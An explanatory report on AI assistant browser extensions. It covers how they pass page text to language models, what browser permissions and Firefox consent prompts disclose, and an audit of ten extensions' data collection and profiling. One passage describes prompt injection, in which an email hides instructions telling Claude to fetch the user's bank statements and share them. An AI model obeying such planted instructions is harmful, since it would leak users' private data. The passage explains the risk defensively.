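# Third-party browser extensions and the data they pass to language models

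## How does a browser extension connect a web page to a language model?

A browser extension is a small program, usually by an outside developer, that a user adds to a web browser such as Chrome, Edge or Firefox. It can read and change the pages the user opens. Ad blockers, password managers and coupon finders are extensions, and many AI assistants are too. These assistants take text from an open page and send it to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model usually runs on servers in a data centre, so the extension carries text between those servers and the page, which is open in the user's browser and often behind a login that outside servers can't get past.

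### The parts of an extension

An extension that works on web pages typically has two parts. One of them, the content script, runs inside the page. It can read the page and add to it, for example by putting a "summarise" button above an email. Developers can list the script's target websites in a file inside the extension, or register the script later, while the extension is running. According to Google's developer reference page *Content scripts*, late registration is suitable when the websites are not known in advance, or when the script should not always run on them.

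The background worker runs outside any page. Google's developer documentation describes it as a script that responds to events, processes data and coordinates the rest of the extension. It exchanges messages with the content script. Usually, the content script reads the page and the background worker communicates with outside servers.

People get extensions from online stores, the best known of which is the Chrome Web Store. Each extension's listing there includes a description, screenshots, a rough count of users and the publisher's own statement of what data the extension collects. The publisher is whoever releases the extension and its updates through a store account, whether one person or a large firm.

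The browser automatically downloads new versions of an installed extension and normally installs them without asking the user. These silent updates deliver security fixes quickly, but they can also change an extension after someone has reviewed it. Whoever controls the publisher's store account controls what future versions contain.

### Wrapper extensions and why people install them

A wrapper extension offers an AI assistant by sending the user's questions and page content to a language model run by another company. The extension's publisher supplies the button, the side panel and some instructions, and the model company does the expensive work of training and running the model.

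Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, audited ten of the most widely installed AI search assistants for Chrome, with install counts from 30,000 to 4 million (Sider). Most of the assistants let the user choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The most common default was a small, cheap OpenAI model.

People install wrappers mostly because the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites cannot read the user's other tabs, so the user has to copy text across and explain where it came from. Reviews of OpenAI's own extension emphasize the same convenience. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* praises being able to ask about the open page without copying links or paragraphs into a chat, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* calls the end of copying and pasting the biggest change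 in a July 2026 update.

Vekaria and colleagues sort the assistants by what they do:

- Search sidebars put a model's answer next to the ordinary search results. They usually summarise pages and answer questions about them as well.
- Writing and email helpers draft replies and social media posts, condense meeting transcripts or explain videos. Some adapt to the way a person writes.
- Automation tools fill in forms, pull data out of pages, schedule tasks or carry out other chores.

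The categories overlap. All ten audited products counted as search assistants, but they worked on any web page. An extension's category matters less to its user than whether it can click and type in the page or only return text.

### One email, followed through

When someone uses a wrapper extension to summarise an email from their landlord, several companies may handle the text before the summary appears.

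1. The page. The email service has sent the message to the browser, which has decrypted and displayed it. The landlord, the email services at both ends and the user's browser all have a copy already.
2. The content script. The click sets it reading. It may take only the body of the message, or it may take the whole page, including the subject lines of other emails down the side. Nothing has left the computer yet, but the extension now has the text.
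3. The background worker. It receives the text from the content script and puts it together with the user's request, the choice of model and, often, details about the user, the device or the page. It may also save the exchange on the computer. Two of the ten extensions that Vekaria and colleagues tested, Harpa and one named Copilot: AI Assistant, kept the full chat history in the worker's storage, where it can outlast the browsing session. Anyone who gets into that browser profile could then find a copy.
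4. The publisher's server. The worker sends the bundle over an encrypted connection. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers along the way, but it ends at the publisher's server, which has to read the text in order to pass it on. The publisher can now keep a copy, and so can any hosting or analytics company it shares the text with.
5. The model company. The publisher's server adds instructions of its own, known as a system prompt, and forwards everything through the model company's programming interface. The model company can now hold the email too. Because the request arrives under the publisher's account, the publisher's agreement with the model company governs how long the text stays there. The user has no part in that agreement.
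6. The way back. The summary returns through the publisher's server and the background worker to the user's screen. Each party on the route can keep the summary alongside the email.

The landlord, meanwhile, agreed to none of this and has no way of knowing that it happened.

A careful publisher might delete the text within seconds even though it could keep it, but hardly any outsider can check. Vekaria and colleagues ran a laptop's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet, and set it to decrypt that traffic. They could see what each extension sent to its publisher's server, but not what the server then stored or forwarded. They could tell which model an extension had requested, because the model's name appeared in the request, but Sider, Perplexity and Harpa used custom models, which made their workings harder to establish.

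Sider and Copilot: AI Assistant began generating an answer as soon as the user submitted a web search, without waiting to be invoked. Five of the others responded only when the user invoked them, and the remaining three combined the two approaches.

### Three ways to arrange the connection

The email above went through the publisher's server, as is usual for a wrapper. Nine of the ten assistants in the audit generated their answers this way. This arrangement lets the publisher switch models, limit free use and charge a subscription. It also means that a company the user may never have heard of can read everything the user submits.

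With the tenth assistant, ChatGPT for Google, users linked their own ChatGPT account to the extension, and queries then went directly from the browser to ChatGPT. TO500IN100 Agency's *ChatGPT Side Panel*, a simpler product of the same kind, opens ChatGPT beside the current page using the login already in the browser. A small advertisement at the bottom of the panel pays for it.

Here the question and answer do not pass through the publisher's server, and the user's privacy settings with the chatbot company apply to the conversation. This is an improvement, but the publisher's code still runs in the browser and may still handle the text, so a silent update could start sending a copy elsewhere. The code also runs alongside a logged-in chatbot account, which may contain years of conversations.

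OpenAI has started to offer a more formal version of this arrangement. From September 29, 2026, some paying subscribers could let participating apps draw on the usage included in their ChatGPT plan, in a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* states that this sharing does not give the app access to the person's conversations or memory. If browser extensions adopted this option, they would have less reason to rely on the user's full login. However, the restriction covers only data leaving ChatGPT and would not limit what an extension reads from an email page.

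In the remaining arrangement, the model company publishes the extension. Such an extension is one kind of built-in assistant, a term that also covers assistants supplied by the browser's maker, such as Google's Gemini in Chrome. OpenAI has moved toward this arrangement. It scheduled its own browser, Atlas, to stop working on August 9, 2026, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users who wanted help inside Chrome to the company's extension. By the end of that month, the extension also supported Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

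An update on October 15, 2026 expanded what the ChatGPT extension can do. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes its two modes. In Chat, ChatGPT can gather information from the user's open tabs. In Work, it can use those tabs to send messages, fill in forms and download files, typically on sites where the user has already signed in. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the example of pulling receipts from Gmail and submitting them on an employer's reimbursement page. OpenAI announced the update for all plans, including free ones, but Rijo thought it unclear whether every plan included control of tabs.

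Anthropic's extension, Claude in Chrome, is for paying subscribers. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a side panel in which Claude reads the current tab and can click, type and move between pages. If the landlord's email goes through this extension, fewer companies hold it, because the publisher and the model company are the same firm. That firm may receive more data, however. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens the panel, and anything visible in a tab where it is working becomes part of the conversation. If an inbox is on the screen, that could include the names and subject lines of unrelated messages. For most subscribers, Anthropic saves these sessions to their accounts so that they can reopen them on another device. In the default mode, an automated safety check reviews Claude's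 actions, and Anthropic can keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of that check.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction for a related product, the Chrome extension for its coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company keeps no separate, complete record of what happens in the browser, but it does store whatever becomes part of the task, including page text and screenshots. OpenAI would therefore store an email that someone asks Codex to summarise.

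A model company's own extension removes the unfamiliar third party between the user and the model. But it also gathers more data in one place, under the user's account, and tends to have more power to act.

### Data going out, instructions coming in

One of the two risks on this path is that data leaves the browser and reaches someone the user did not mean to give it to. Wrapper extensions are a clear example because they work by sending page content elsewhere, and a user cannot readily tell a necessary transfer from an excessive one.

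An extension without AI features can cause the same harm, even to someone who uses chatbots only on their official websites. Because a chatbot conversation is displayed as a web page, a coupon finder with permission to read all websites can use its content script to read both the questions and the answers in ChatGPT or Claude. The chatbot company's encryption does not prevent this, because the browser has already decrypted the page to display it.

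The other danger is that a page can manipulate the model through prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the page's content as input, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish which words carry the user's authority.

Anthropic illustrates the problem with an ordinary-looking email that contains invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. When the user clicks "summarise", the extension passes these instructions to the model along with the visible text. If the extension can only return text, the likely damage is a false or misleading summary. If it can also open tabs and send messages from signed-in accounts, the instructions might trigger actions that could send private data out of the browser.

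Data can leak directly if the extension's publisher is careless or dishonest, or if someone else has taken over the extension. Prompt injection can happen even when the publisher is entirely honest, because the attacker only has to get text in front of the model, and anyone can send an email. Replacing an obscure wrapper with the model company's own extension reduces the risk of a direct leak, because the data no longer passes through an unknown third party. The risk of prompt injection remains, and a successful attacker can do more if the assistant is able to act on the page.

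## What can an extension read, and what does the user agree to?

An extension can read web pages only if its developer requests that access in the manifest, a file inside the extension that lists the websites and browser features it needs. Chrome shows some of these requests as short warnings before installation, and the user can accept them all or cancel.

Google's *Declare permissions* separates the requests that Chrome handles at installation from optional permissions, which an extension asks for while it is running. Either kind can include a named capability, such as reading cookies, or a host permission, the right to read and change pages on named websites or on all of them. Google encourages optional permissions so that developers can explain each request when it comes up. For instance, an email assistant could wait to ask for access to a news site until someone first wanted help there.

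### The main permissions and their warnings

Host permissions matter most for an AI assistant. According to *Browser extension permissions* (Rijo, 2026), an extension with access to all sites can read login forms, copy webmail, rewrite checkout links and act inside signed-in pages.

The table covers the permissions most relevant to assistants. Most of the warnings come from Google's *Permissions*, a list of what Chrome extensions can request. The warning for access to a single site comes from an older Google page, *Declare permissions and warn users*.

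| Permission | What it exposes | Warning in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| All websites | The content of every page, including signed-in pages | "Read and change all your data on all websites" |
| One website | The content of pages on that site | "Read and change your data on", followed by the site's name |
| Current tab, on a click | The page in that tab, with its address and title, until the user leaves the site | None |
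| Cookies | Small files that websites store in the browser, often including proof of login | None of its own |
| Open tabs | The addresses and titles of open tabs | "Read your browsing history" |
| Browsing history | The browser's record of past visits | "Read and change your browsing history on all signed-in devices" |
| Monitoring network traffic | The requests that pages make to servers | None of its own |
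| Blocking network traffic by rule | Little by itself, because the browser applies the rules | "Block content on any page" |

Access to cookies and network traffic carries no separate warning, but both also require host permission for the websites concerned, so the user will normally have seen a warning about those sites. The user may not realize, however, that "all your data" includes session tokens. A session token is a stored proof of login, often kept in a cookie, that lets whoever holds it use an account without the password. An extension that copies one may let its publisher into the whole account from another computer, which exposes more than copying a single email would.

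The permission for open tabs lets an extension record browsing as it happens, but not read the text of the pages. Addresses and titles can also be revealing. A tab's title might contain the subject line of an email or the name of a medical condition.

Manifest V3, the current version of Chrome's extension platform, changed how extensions handle network traffic. Under the previous version, an extension could examine every request and choose which ones to block. Most extensions now have to give Chrome a list of rules, and the browser does the blocking. Rijo explains that this lets an ad blocker work without access to the sensitive data in those requests. However, the permission to monitor traffic still exists, and an extension that also has access to all websites can watch traffic on all of them.

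The number of warnings is a poor guide to how much an extension can see. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome leaves out the warning for open tabs if the extension also requests access to all websites. An extension could therefore request access to all websites, open tabs and cookies, along with the ability to monitor network activity and insert scripts into pages, and the user would see only one warning. An extension that requests permission to manage bookmarks, manage downloads and display notifications would produce three warnings, although none of those permissions would let it read a web page.

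The single-line warning also doesn't show users how an extension could get at the content of pages, only that it could. Google lists the same "all your data on all websites" warning for capturing a tab and for routing the browser's traffic through a proxy server. The warning also appears, with a second line, for the browser's debugging tools, which an extension can use without any host permission.

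Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions* also gives users a rough scale of risk. It rates access to every website as a medium alert, even though its examples of the data at stake include a bank account. The high alert is for software that can reach almost anything on the computer, including personal files and the webcam. For someone who keeps email, documents and money on websites, the two levels may carry similar risks in practice.

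### Forty pages in a day

Suppose someone opens 40 ordinary web pages in a day: 12 in webmail, 8 on a news site, 6 in a chatbot, 4 at a bank and 10 elsewhere. They use an assistant twice, to summarise one email and one news article. The assistant's access determines how many of the 40 pages it could read.

| Access | Pages the extension can read | Pages the user wanted help with that it can read |
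|---|---|---|
| On a click | 2, or 7 if the user keeps browsing in the same tabs | 2 |
| Webmail only | 12 | 1 |
| Webmail and the news site | 20 | 2 |
| All sites | 40 | 2 |

Click-only access begins when the user clicks the extension's button, picks it from a menu, presses its keyboard shortcut or accepts its suggestion in the address bar. It ends when the user closes the tab or goes to a different website. If the user summarizes two pages and closes the tab or changes websites immediately after each summary, the extension can read only those two pages.

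The higher figure is seven because access continues while the tab stays on the same site. In Google's example, a user invokes an extension on a site's front page and then opens another page on that site, and the extension can read the second page too. If our user opens three more emails and two more articles in the same tabs after getting the summaries, the extension can read those five as well. It cannot read the bank, the chatbot or anything in another tab.

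With access to webmail alone, the extension can read all 12 webmail pages, though the user asked about only one, and it cannot summarise the news article. So for an occasional user, one-site access exposes more pages than click-only access and is less useful. It makes more sense for someone who wants help with nearly every email, since it saves clicks and exposes few extra pages.

All-sites access covers every page, including the four at the bank and the six in the chatbot. But in Chrome, an extension can read incognito windows and files stored on the computer only if the user separately turns on that access. The count of 40 assumes the user did all of the day's browsing in normal windows.

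The table shows what the assistant could read, but an assistant with access to all sites might read only the two pages it needs. The extra access becomes important if the publisher changes the product or someone else gets control of it. Google argues for click-only access because an attacker who compromised such an extension would have to wait for the user to invoke it, whereas one who compromised an extension with permanent access would get everything that extension had.

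Some features, such as showing answers beside search results or putting a "draft reply" button inside every email, require the extension to run in the page before the user does anything. This justifies standing access to a search engine or an email service, but doesn't by itself justify access to a bank's site.

### How browsers let users choose sites

After installation, a Chrome extension has access by default to every site it requested, Rijo notes. Since version 70, released in 2018, users have been able to limit that access to particular sites or to when they click the extension. If a user never changes this setting, an assistant that requested access to all sites can therefore read all 40 pages. Microsoft Edge uses the same permission model.

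Rijo describes Firefox's approach as stricter. Since version 127, released in June 2024, Firefox has asked for host permissions when a user installs a Manifest V3 extension, and the user can withdraw them at any time. In how they handle host permissions, the practical difference between Firefox and Chrome seems small. Both browsers ask before the user has tried the extension, and both leave it to the user to restrict access afterwards.

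Safari instead requests permission for each website separately, and the user can grant access for one day or permanently. The person in the example could allow the assistant on webmail and the news site for a day. The assistant could then read 20 pages, as in the third row of the table, but the permission would expire automatically. It couldn't read the bank or chatbot sites unless the user specifically allowed each one. This approach produces more permission prompts, and a user who always chose permanent access would gradually let the assistant read many sites.

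### Permission to read and permission to send

These choices all cover what an extension may read, but they barely cover where it may send the material or what anyone may do with it afterwards.

None of the permission warnings in Google's reference list mentions sending data to an outside server. Their verbs are mostly "read", "change", "capture" and "manage". The closest is "Communicate with cooperating native applications", which refers to other programs on the user's own computer.

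Host permissions partly affect where data goes, because they let the extension's background worker make requests to the websites they cover. Permission for all websites doesn't restrict the destination at all. An extension with narrower access can still contact its publisher's server, because the publisher can configure the server to accept the extension's requests.

Two extensions may both ask for access to all websites and use it differently. One might darken pages for easier reading at night and transmit nothing, while the other sends a copy of every page to its publisher. Chrome shows the same warning for both. A user who accepts it agrees to let the extension read the pages, but has to look elsewhere to learn whether the text leaves the browser.

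A browser could try to close this gap by asking the user to approve each server that an extension contacts. With a wrapper extension, however, the approved server would belong to the publisher, who could still pass the text on to a model company, an advertiser or a data broker. Controlling the purpose of a transfer is even harder, because the browser cannot tell whether a page is being sent to be summarised or to be sold.

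### Do disclosures and policies fill the gap?

Browser makers address how extensions send and use data mainly through rules for publishers. Chrome Web Store publishers must state what data they collect, and Google requires every extension to have a single purpose. In its guidelines, Google also tells developers to request only the permissions that support the extension's main function.

Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* are more explicit about data leaving the browser. An extension may transmit only the data it needs to work, and may use that data only for the purpose it was sent for. It may send information about a user's browsing only as part of its main function. Before it transmits any personal data, it must describe what kind and get the user's active agreement. These policies apply to every Firefox extension, including those installed from outside Mozilla's store.

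Mozilla's policies limit what an extension may send, which the permissions do not. Suppose an assistant offers summaries on request, and a user visits 40 pages and asks for summaries of two. Under the policies, the assistant may send those two pages but not the other 38. Mozilla can reject or block an extension that breaks the rules.

However, the protection depends heavily on how the publisher describes the product. If an assistant's stated function is to learn from everything its user reads, sending all 40 pages could count as necessary. The rule also does not technically prevent a transfer. Mozilla can block the extension only after someone notices the violation, and by then the data may have been on the publisher's server for months.

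A good privacy policy can name the company that provides the model and say how many days the publisher keeps the text, which no permission warning does. But Chrome's warnings do not include the policy, and neither users nor outside researchers can see whether the publisher follows it on its server.

Firefox has moved part of the disclosure into the installation prompt. According to Mozilla's *Firefox built-in consent for data collection and transmission*, developers have to declare which types of data their extension sends out of the browser. Eleven categories cover personal data, including health information, passwords and other login details, personal communications, browsing activity and website content. A twelfth covers technical data such as crash reports. Developers mark a type of data as required if the extension cannot work without it. Firefox shows the required types at installation,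 and the user can accept them or cancel. Optional types of personal data are off by default, and the extension has to request them later. Technical data must be optional, and the user can switch it off during installation.

An assistant that summarises emails would have to declare that it collects at least personal communications. An extension that sends no data has to declare that too. Mozilla's sample extension requests access to all websites and to bookmarks but declares that it collects no data. Firefox should therefore show different prompts for the page-darkening extension and the page-copying one, as long as both developers tell the truth.

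Firefox's data consent system works in version 140 and later on desktop computers and version 142 and later on Android. Mozilla's *Announcing data collection consent changes for new Firefox extensions* (2025) made declarations compulsory for new extensions from November 3, 2025, but exempted new versions of existing ones. Mozilla planned to include all extensions in the first half of 2026, but in July 2026 it was still telling developers in its guide that older extensions would have to comply "at a later date".

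Even a complete declaration gives the type of data but not the recipient, so a user who agrees to share personal communications does not learn from the prompt which model company will process them. The developer writes the declaration, and it does not technically prevent undeclared collection. Mozilla's *New Extension Data Consent Experience now available in Firefox Nightly* (2025) states that the company was changing neither its policies nor "how extensions can collect data". Mozilla aimed to make compliance easier for developers and the process less confusing for users.

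Users may not read the new notices as Mozilla intended. In September, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Mozilla's new data disclosure policy is backfiring on trusted extension developers* that blunt warnings had set off false alarms about trusted extensions. One case appears in a discussion on Mozilla's forum, *The new data transmission permissions seem to be misleading to users*. The developer of an extension that shows YouTube dislike counts wrote that it sends only random user identifiers and video identifiers. After the developer filled in the declaration, many reviewers became convinced that the extension was stealing their data from every website, although it has access only to YouTube. One user disabled it and later called the notices very misleading.

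These anecdotes, some of them from developers who have a reason to want gentler notices, cannot show how most people understand the prompts. Still, the misunderstanding is easy to explain, because "browsing activity" could mean a list of YouTube videos or the address of every page a person visits. The reviewers also seem to have combined the two halves of the prompt incorrectly, taking a statement about the type of data as one about which sites it came from.

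### What happens to consent when an extension updates

People usually consent once, at installation, but the extension keeps changing. Chrome requires new consent for an update only if it adds a permission that triggers a warning. Google explains that Chrome then disables the extension until the user accepts. A request for access to more websites can have the same effect.

If an update changes only the code, there is no new permission for Chrome to ask about, and the browser installs it silently. The results can be lopsided. Take an assistant that already has access to all websites and has so far read pages only when the user clicked it:

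- An update that asks to read bookmarks triggers a warning. Chrome disables the assistant until the user agrees.
- An update that adds the cookies permission triggers no warning, because Chrome has none for it. By Google's rule, the assistant keeps running.
- An update that starts sending every page to the publisher, using the access the assistant already has, requires no new permission at all.

Only the first update interrupts the user, although the third affects their privacy far more. Urban VPN, an extension that people installed to route their browsing through another server, began copying its users' chatbot conversations after an update like the third. Manifest V3 bans code loaded from outside the reviewed package, so new behaviour should normally arrive in an update that the store, but not the user, has had a chance to examine.

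This arrangement also gives developers a reason to ask for too much at the start. If an extension first requests access to one website and later needs another, Chrome may disable it for every existing user, and some may never turn it back on. Developers can avoid this by requesting access to all websites from the start. Google instead recommends optional permissions, which let an extension request access to a new site while it continues to run.

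Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a technical document from the open-source project behind Chrome, distinguishes the permissions an extension is using from those the user has granted. An extension that gives up an optional permission loses the access, but Chromium keeps a record of the grant. The extension can later request the same permission and get it back without a new prompt, even if the user has forgotten granting it.

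When an extension's update declares a new required type of data, Firefox shows the user the addition and asks for consent. Mozilla's *Prompt users for data and privacy consents* also requires developers to have existing users opt in if an update collects new personally identifying information. If the page-reading assistant had previously sent only crash reports, an honest developer could not start collecting emails in Firefox without asking.

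A new use for data that the user has already agreed to share is harder to catch. Suppose an email assistant has always declared that it collects personal communications, and its publisher decides to use the emails for advertising as well as for summaries. Firefox displays nothing new because the type of data is the same. Mozilla's policies forbid the new use because the user shared the emails for another purpose, but the browser cannot detect it because it would happen on the publisher's server.

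## What do ordinary AI assistant extensions send to their servers?

When a user asks an AI assistant about a web page, most of the popular extensions that researchers have tested send the page's text to a server, even if the page is a medical record. Some also send data that isn't needed to answer, such as old conversations or what the user has typed into a form. The most detailed evidence comes from Vekaria and colleagues, who recorded the data leaving the browser while they used ten assistants.

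The audited extensions were mainstream products. Sider was the largest, followed by Monica and ChatGPT for Google with 2 million installs each, Merlin with 1 million, MaxAI with 800,000, Perplexity with 500,000 and Harpa with 400,000. Wiseone (90,000), TinaMind (50,000) and Copilot: AI Assistant were smaller. Thomas Claburn, who covered the audit for the technology news site The Register, noted that the names can be misleading, since the publishers of ChatGPT for Google and Copilot: AI Assistant are not affiliated with OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

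### How the audit worked

Vekaria and colleagues chose the most-installed Chrome extensions that could answer a Google search in a side panel, chat about any page and summarise it. They used a proxy to decrypt the laptop's traffic and see what each extension sent and where. They counted a destination as the publisher's server if it belonged to the assistant's own website, and as an outside company otherwise.

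They tested each assistant on 20 websites:

- Ten were public: CNN, Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon, the sports site ESPN, the travel site Expedia, YouTube, the children's site Nick Jr., the conspiracy site Infowars and a gun shop.
- Ten were private, which here means that they required a login or held personal information: a university health portal, Gmail, Facebook, Netflix, Tinder, Chase bank, the US tax agency, the course platform Canvas, the messaging service Slack and a pornography site.

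The researchers tested ten assistants on 20 sites, for a total of 200 tests. On the private sites, they used their own accounts and opened pages with real personal information, such as the record of a doctor's visit. They asked the assistant to summarise the page, then asked a question whose answer was on the page. For the health portal, they asked about the purpose of the visit. For Chase, they asked for the last four digits of the account or card number and the largest amount spent that month.

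Some journalists misread the word "private". BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* reported that Merlin and Sider had recorded activity "on private browsers", which suggests incognito windows. The article also attributed the small Copilot extension to Microsoft.

The researchers invoked the assistant in all 200 tests, so the results show what it sends when someone asks for help with a page, perhaps without thinking about what else is on it. They are not evidence that assistants take medical records without being asked for help.

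The audit found that none of the ten assistants passively monitored ordinary browsing, such as clicks, scrolling and moves between pages, although an extension with access to all websites could do so. The exception was web searches, which Sider and Copilot answered automatically.

Vekaria and colleagues released the first version of their paper in March 2025, so the extensions they tested date from then or earlier. The peer-reviewed version, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium that August, omits Wiseone and covers nine assistants. Its main findings about whole pages, form entries and outside trackers are the same. Since then, a silent update could have changed what any of these extensions sends. A newer audit, *Tracking Conversations* (2026), examines what 20 chatbots expose to outside companies, but only on the chatbots' own websites, so it can't show whether the extensions have changed.

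### How much of the page leaves the browser

Some of the assistants sent a page's visible text, title and address, while others sent the full document object model (DOM), the browser's complete working copy of the page. The DOM can include link addresses, labels and text that the page doesn't currently display.

Vekaria told Claburn that on the health portal, Sider, Merlin and Harpa sent the full version, including medical history and details that identified the patient. Monica, ChatGPT for Google, MaxAI and Wiseone sent plain text. The difference may not matter much for a medical record, because the plain text already contains the diagnosis. Seven of the ten assistants therefore sent the substance of the record, and assistants could answer follow-up questions about the patient's history.

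The researchers also saw assistants send course grades and exam results from Canvas, personal messages from Slack, and whole email threads with the addresses of the correspondents, who had no say in this.

The published accounts don't entirely agree on which assistants took full copies of pages. The conclusion of the paper's first version lists Harpa and Copilot, while Vekaria's list for the health portal has Sider, Merlin and Harpa. The two lists may cover different pages. Only Harpa is on both, and the paper reports that Harpa took the full DOM on all 20 sites.

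By contrast, TinaMind never captured a complete page. It captured mainly the part visible on the screen and often got numbers wrong even there. Perplexity and Wiseone exposed less by design. Perplexity's server fetched pages by their addresses, so it couldn't access content that required a login, and Wiseone asked for consent on each new site.

All the assistants gave poor answers on the bank, dating, streaming and pornography sites. At Chase, for example, they left out the card digits and transaction amounts or got them wrong. Vekaria and colleagues take this partly as a sign that most extensions handle private sites with care. But they also explain that the assistants missed shadow elements, which are parts of a page that its designers have separated from the main document. If that is the reason, the bank details stayed in the browser because the extensions read the page poorly, and an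 extension's publisher could remove that protection by improving its page reader.

Deliberate refusals were rare. Perplexity and Wiseone declined to discuss the pornography site because of its explicit content, but both still suggested links to pornography afterwards. The assistants did not similarly refuse to discuss medical records. Refusals also give limited privacy protection, since the text may already have reached the server by the time the model declines.

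### What else the assistants sent

Merlin was the only assistant that collected what users had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the tax agency's refund page. This is the clearest case in the audit of an assistant taking more than it needed, because explaining a tax form requires the form's wording but not the user's Social Security number.

Monica, Sider and Merlin sent Google's search results to their servers along with the user's query. Merlin sent the top ten results, with their web addresses and the text Google displayed. Search results can give a model information newer than its training data. But Google may have chosen the results partly based on what it knows about the user, and the assistant's publisher receives those results.

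Four assistants (Merlin, MaxAI, Harpa and Copilot) also sent earlier messages from the user's chats. Some of this is normal, because a language model doesn't remember a conversation by itself and the software has to resend earlier messages for a follow-up question to make sense. But Harpa and Copilot sent the user's entire chat history, back to the first conversation, with every new query. If someone had asked about a medical test in January, these assistants would send that exchange again with a question about a recipe in March.

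Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants carried information from one website to another. They typed "I like apples" into the assistant's chat on one page, then moved to a different page and asked whether they liked apples. Wiseone and ChatGPT for Google had retained the information. The other eight had not, so what a person discusses with them on one site is less likely to affect their answers on another.

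### Which outside companies received data

Five of the ten assistants sent data to analytics companies, which help publishers measure how people use their products. An appendix to the peer-reviewed paper repeats this finding.

| Assistant | What it sent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | The user's questions, word for word, and identifiers for the user and the chat | Google Analytics |
| Sider | Identifiers for the user and the chat | Google Analytics |
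| TinaMind | Identifiers for the user and the chat | A related Google analytics service |
| Harpa | The address of the page and of the page before it | Mixpanel |
| MaxAI | The address of the page and of the page before it | Mixpanel |

An identifier is a string of characters that lets a company recognise the same user or conversation again. It reveals little alone but can connect many separate records. A page's address may reveal much more, for instance if it contains the name of an illness. Merlin's practice of giving Google people's questions looks the hardest to justify, because a publisher can count questions without sharing them.

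The researchers argue that publishers could use this data for advertising. They say Google could link the identifiers from TinaMind to the cookies it uses on its own sites, and the publisher could then target ads at groups of users across Google's services. Mixpanel offers session replay, which reconstructs what a person did on the screen. The audit found no publisher using the data in these ways, but it could not have detected such use.

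The events sent to Mixpanel included one named "page_view", a label that analytics software typically uses when someone opens a page. If Harpa or MaxAI sent it for every website the user visited, that would be passive monitoring and would contradict the finding that no assistant monitored ordinary browsing. But the event may have covered only the extension's own screens, or pages where the user had called up the assistant.

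### Did the assistants build profiles of their users?

Besides tracking what left the browser, Vekaria and colleagues tested whether assistants remembered personal traits and used them later. They invented a rich man from Southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked horse sports, and tested five of his traits: location, age, gender, wealth and interests. For each trait, they asked a question that the assistant could answer only with yes or no, such as "Am I rich?"

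They asked the questions in four scenarios:

- In the control, they gave the assistant no information about the user beforehand.
- In the search scenario, they typed revealing statements into Google, such as one about living in Beverly Hills. If the assistant didn't respond automatically, they put the statement to it directly. They then asked the matching question in the assistant's chat.
- In the browsing scenario, they visited ten web pages, two for each trait, and didn't use the assistant until afterwards.
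- In the summary scenario, they visited the same pages and had the assistant summarise each one.

With ten assistants, this made 40 experiments. The researchers ran each experiment three times and kept the majority answer, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The table shows how many of the five traits got a yes from each assistant, as reported in the first version of the paper.

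| Assistant | Control | Search | Browsing | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Monica | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| ChatGPT for Google | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Merlin | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MaxAI | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harpa | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiseone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TinaMind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The search column has 38 yeses out of a possible 50, but many of them required very little inference. If a user mentions living in Beverly Hills and then asks in the same chat "Do I live in Southern California?", a chatbot that says yes is only using what the user just told it.

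The researchers therefore repeated the questions in a new tab. They also asked for three holiday activities and counted the answer as personalised if at least one involved horses. Harpa had answered yes to all five questions in the original chat but retained nothing in the new tab. The first version of the paper reported that ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider both remembered the traits and personalised their suggestions across tabs. The appendix to the peer-reviewed version lists only Monica and Sider.

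In the control test, before the researchers had told them anything, those same two assistants answered yes when asked whether the user was born in the 1980s and whether the user liked equestrian sports. Both also suggested a horse-related holiday activity. Their later yes answers about age and interests therefore don't show that they had learned anything from the user's searches.

Several things could explain the faulty controls. Vekaria and colleagues suspect that the assistants treated the test questions as hints about the user, for example by inferring an interest in horse sports from a question about them. Data from an earlier test might also have survived. The researchers opened a new account for each experiment where they could, but some assistants accepted only a Google or Apple login, so for those they reused one Google account and deleted its history. They acknowledge that a publisher's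 server could have kept a copy. The researchers may also have encouraged guessing by telling the assistant to act as an intelligent investigator and answer only yes or no.

Guessing could easily produce a wrong answer about someone's birth decade, but it is a less convincing explanation for the holiday suggestions, because the researchers had chosen an unusual hobby to avoid accidental matches. If Monica and Sider were using the earlier questions, they did keep information from one tab to the next, but that information came from the user's chats.

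Both assistants answered no to the questions about location, gender and wealth in the control, and yes after the searches. This is reasonable evidence that they can retain what a person tells them.

The browsing scenario comes closest to what people usually fear, an assistant that learns about them by watching where they go online. It produced seven yeses out of 50, and four were the same answers that Sider and Monica had given in the control. The other three came from Merlin, on interests, and MaxAI, on age and interests. The researchers asked these questions in the tab they had been browsing in, and the last page on their list was a horse-racing calendar. If it was still open, an assistant could have worked out the interest in horses from that page alone. This wouldn't explain MaxAI's answer about age, but one answer is weak evidence that an assistant had built a profile of the user.

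Summaries also produced seven "yes" answers, four of which differed from the control. Two of those four came from Copilot, which retained the user's location and interests in a new tab. Some assistants may therefore have gained a little information about the user through summarising.

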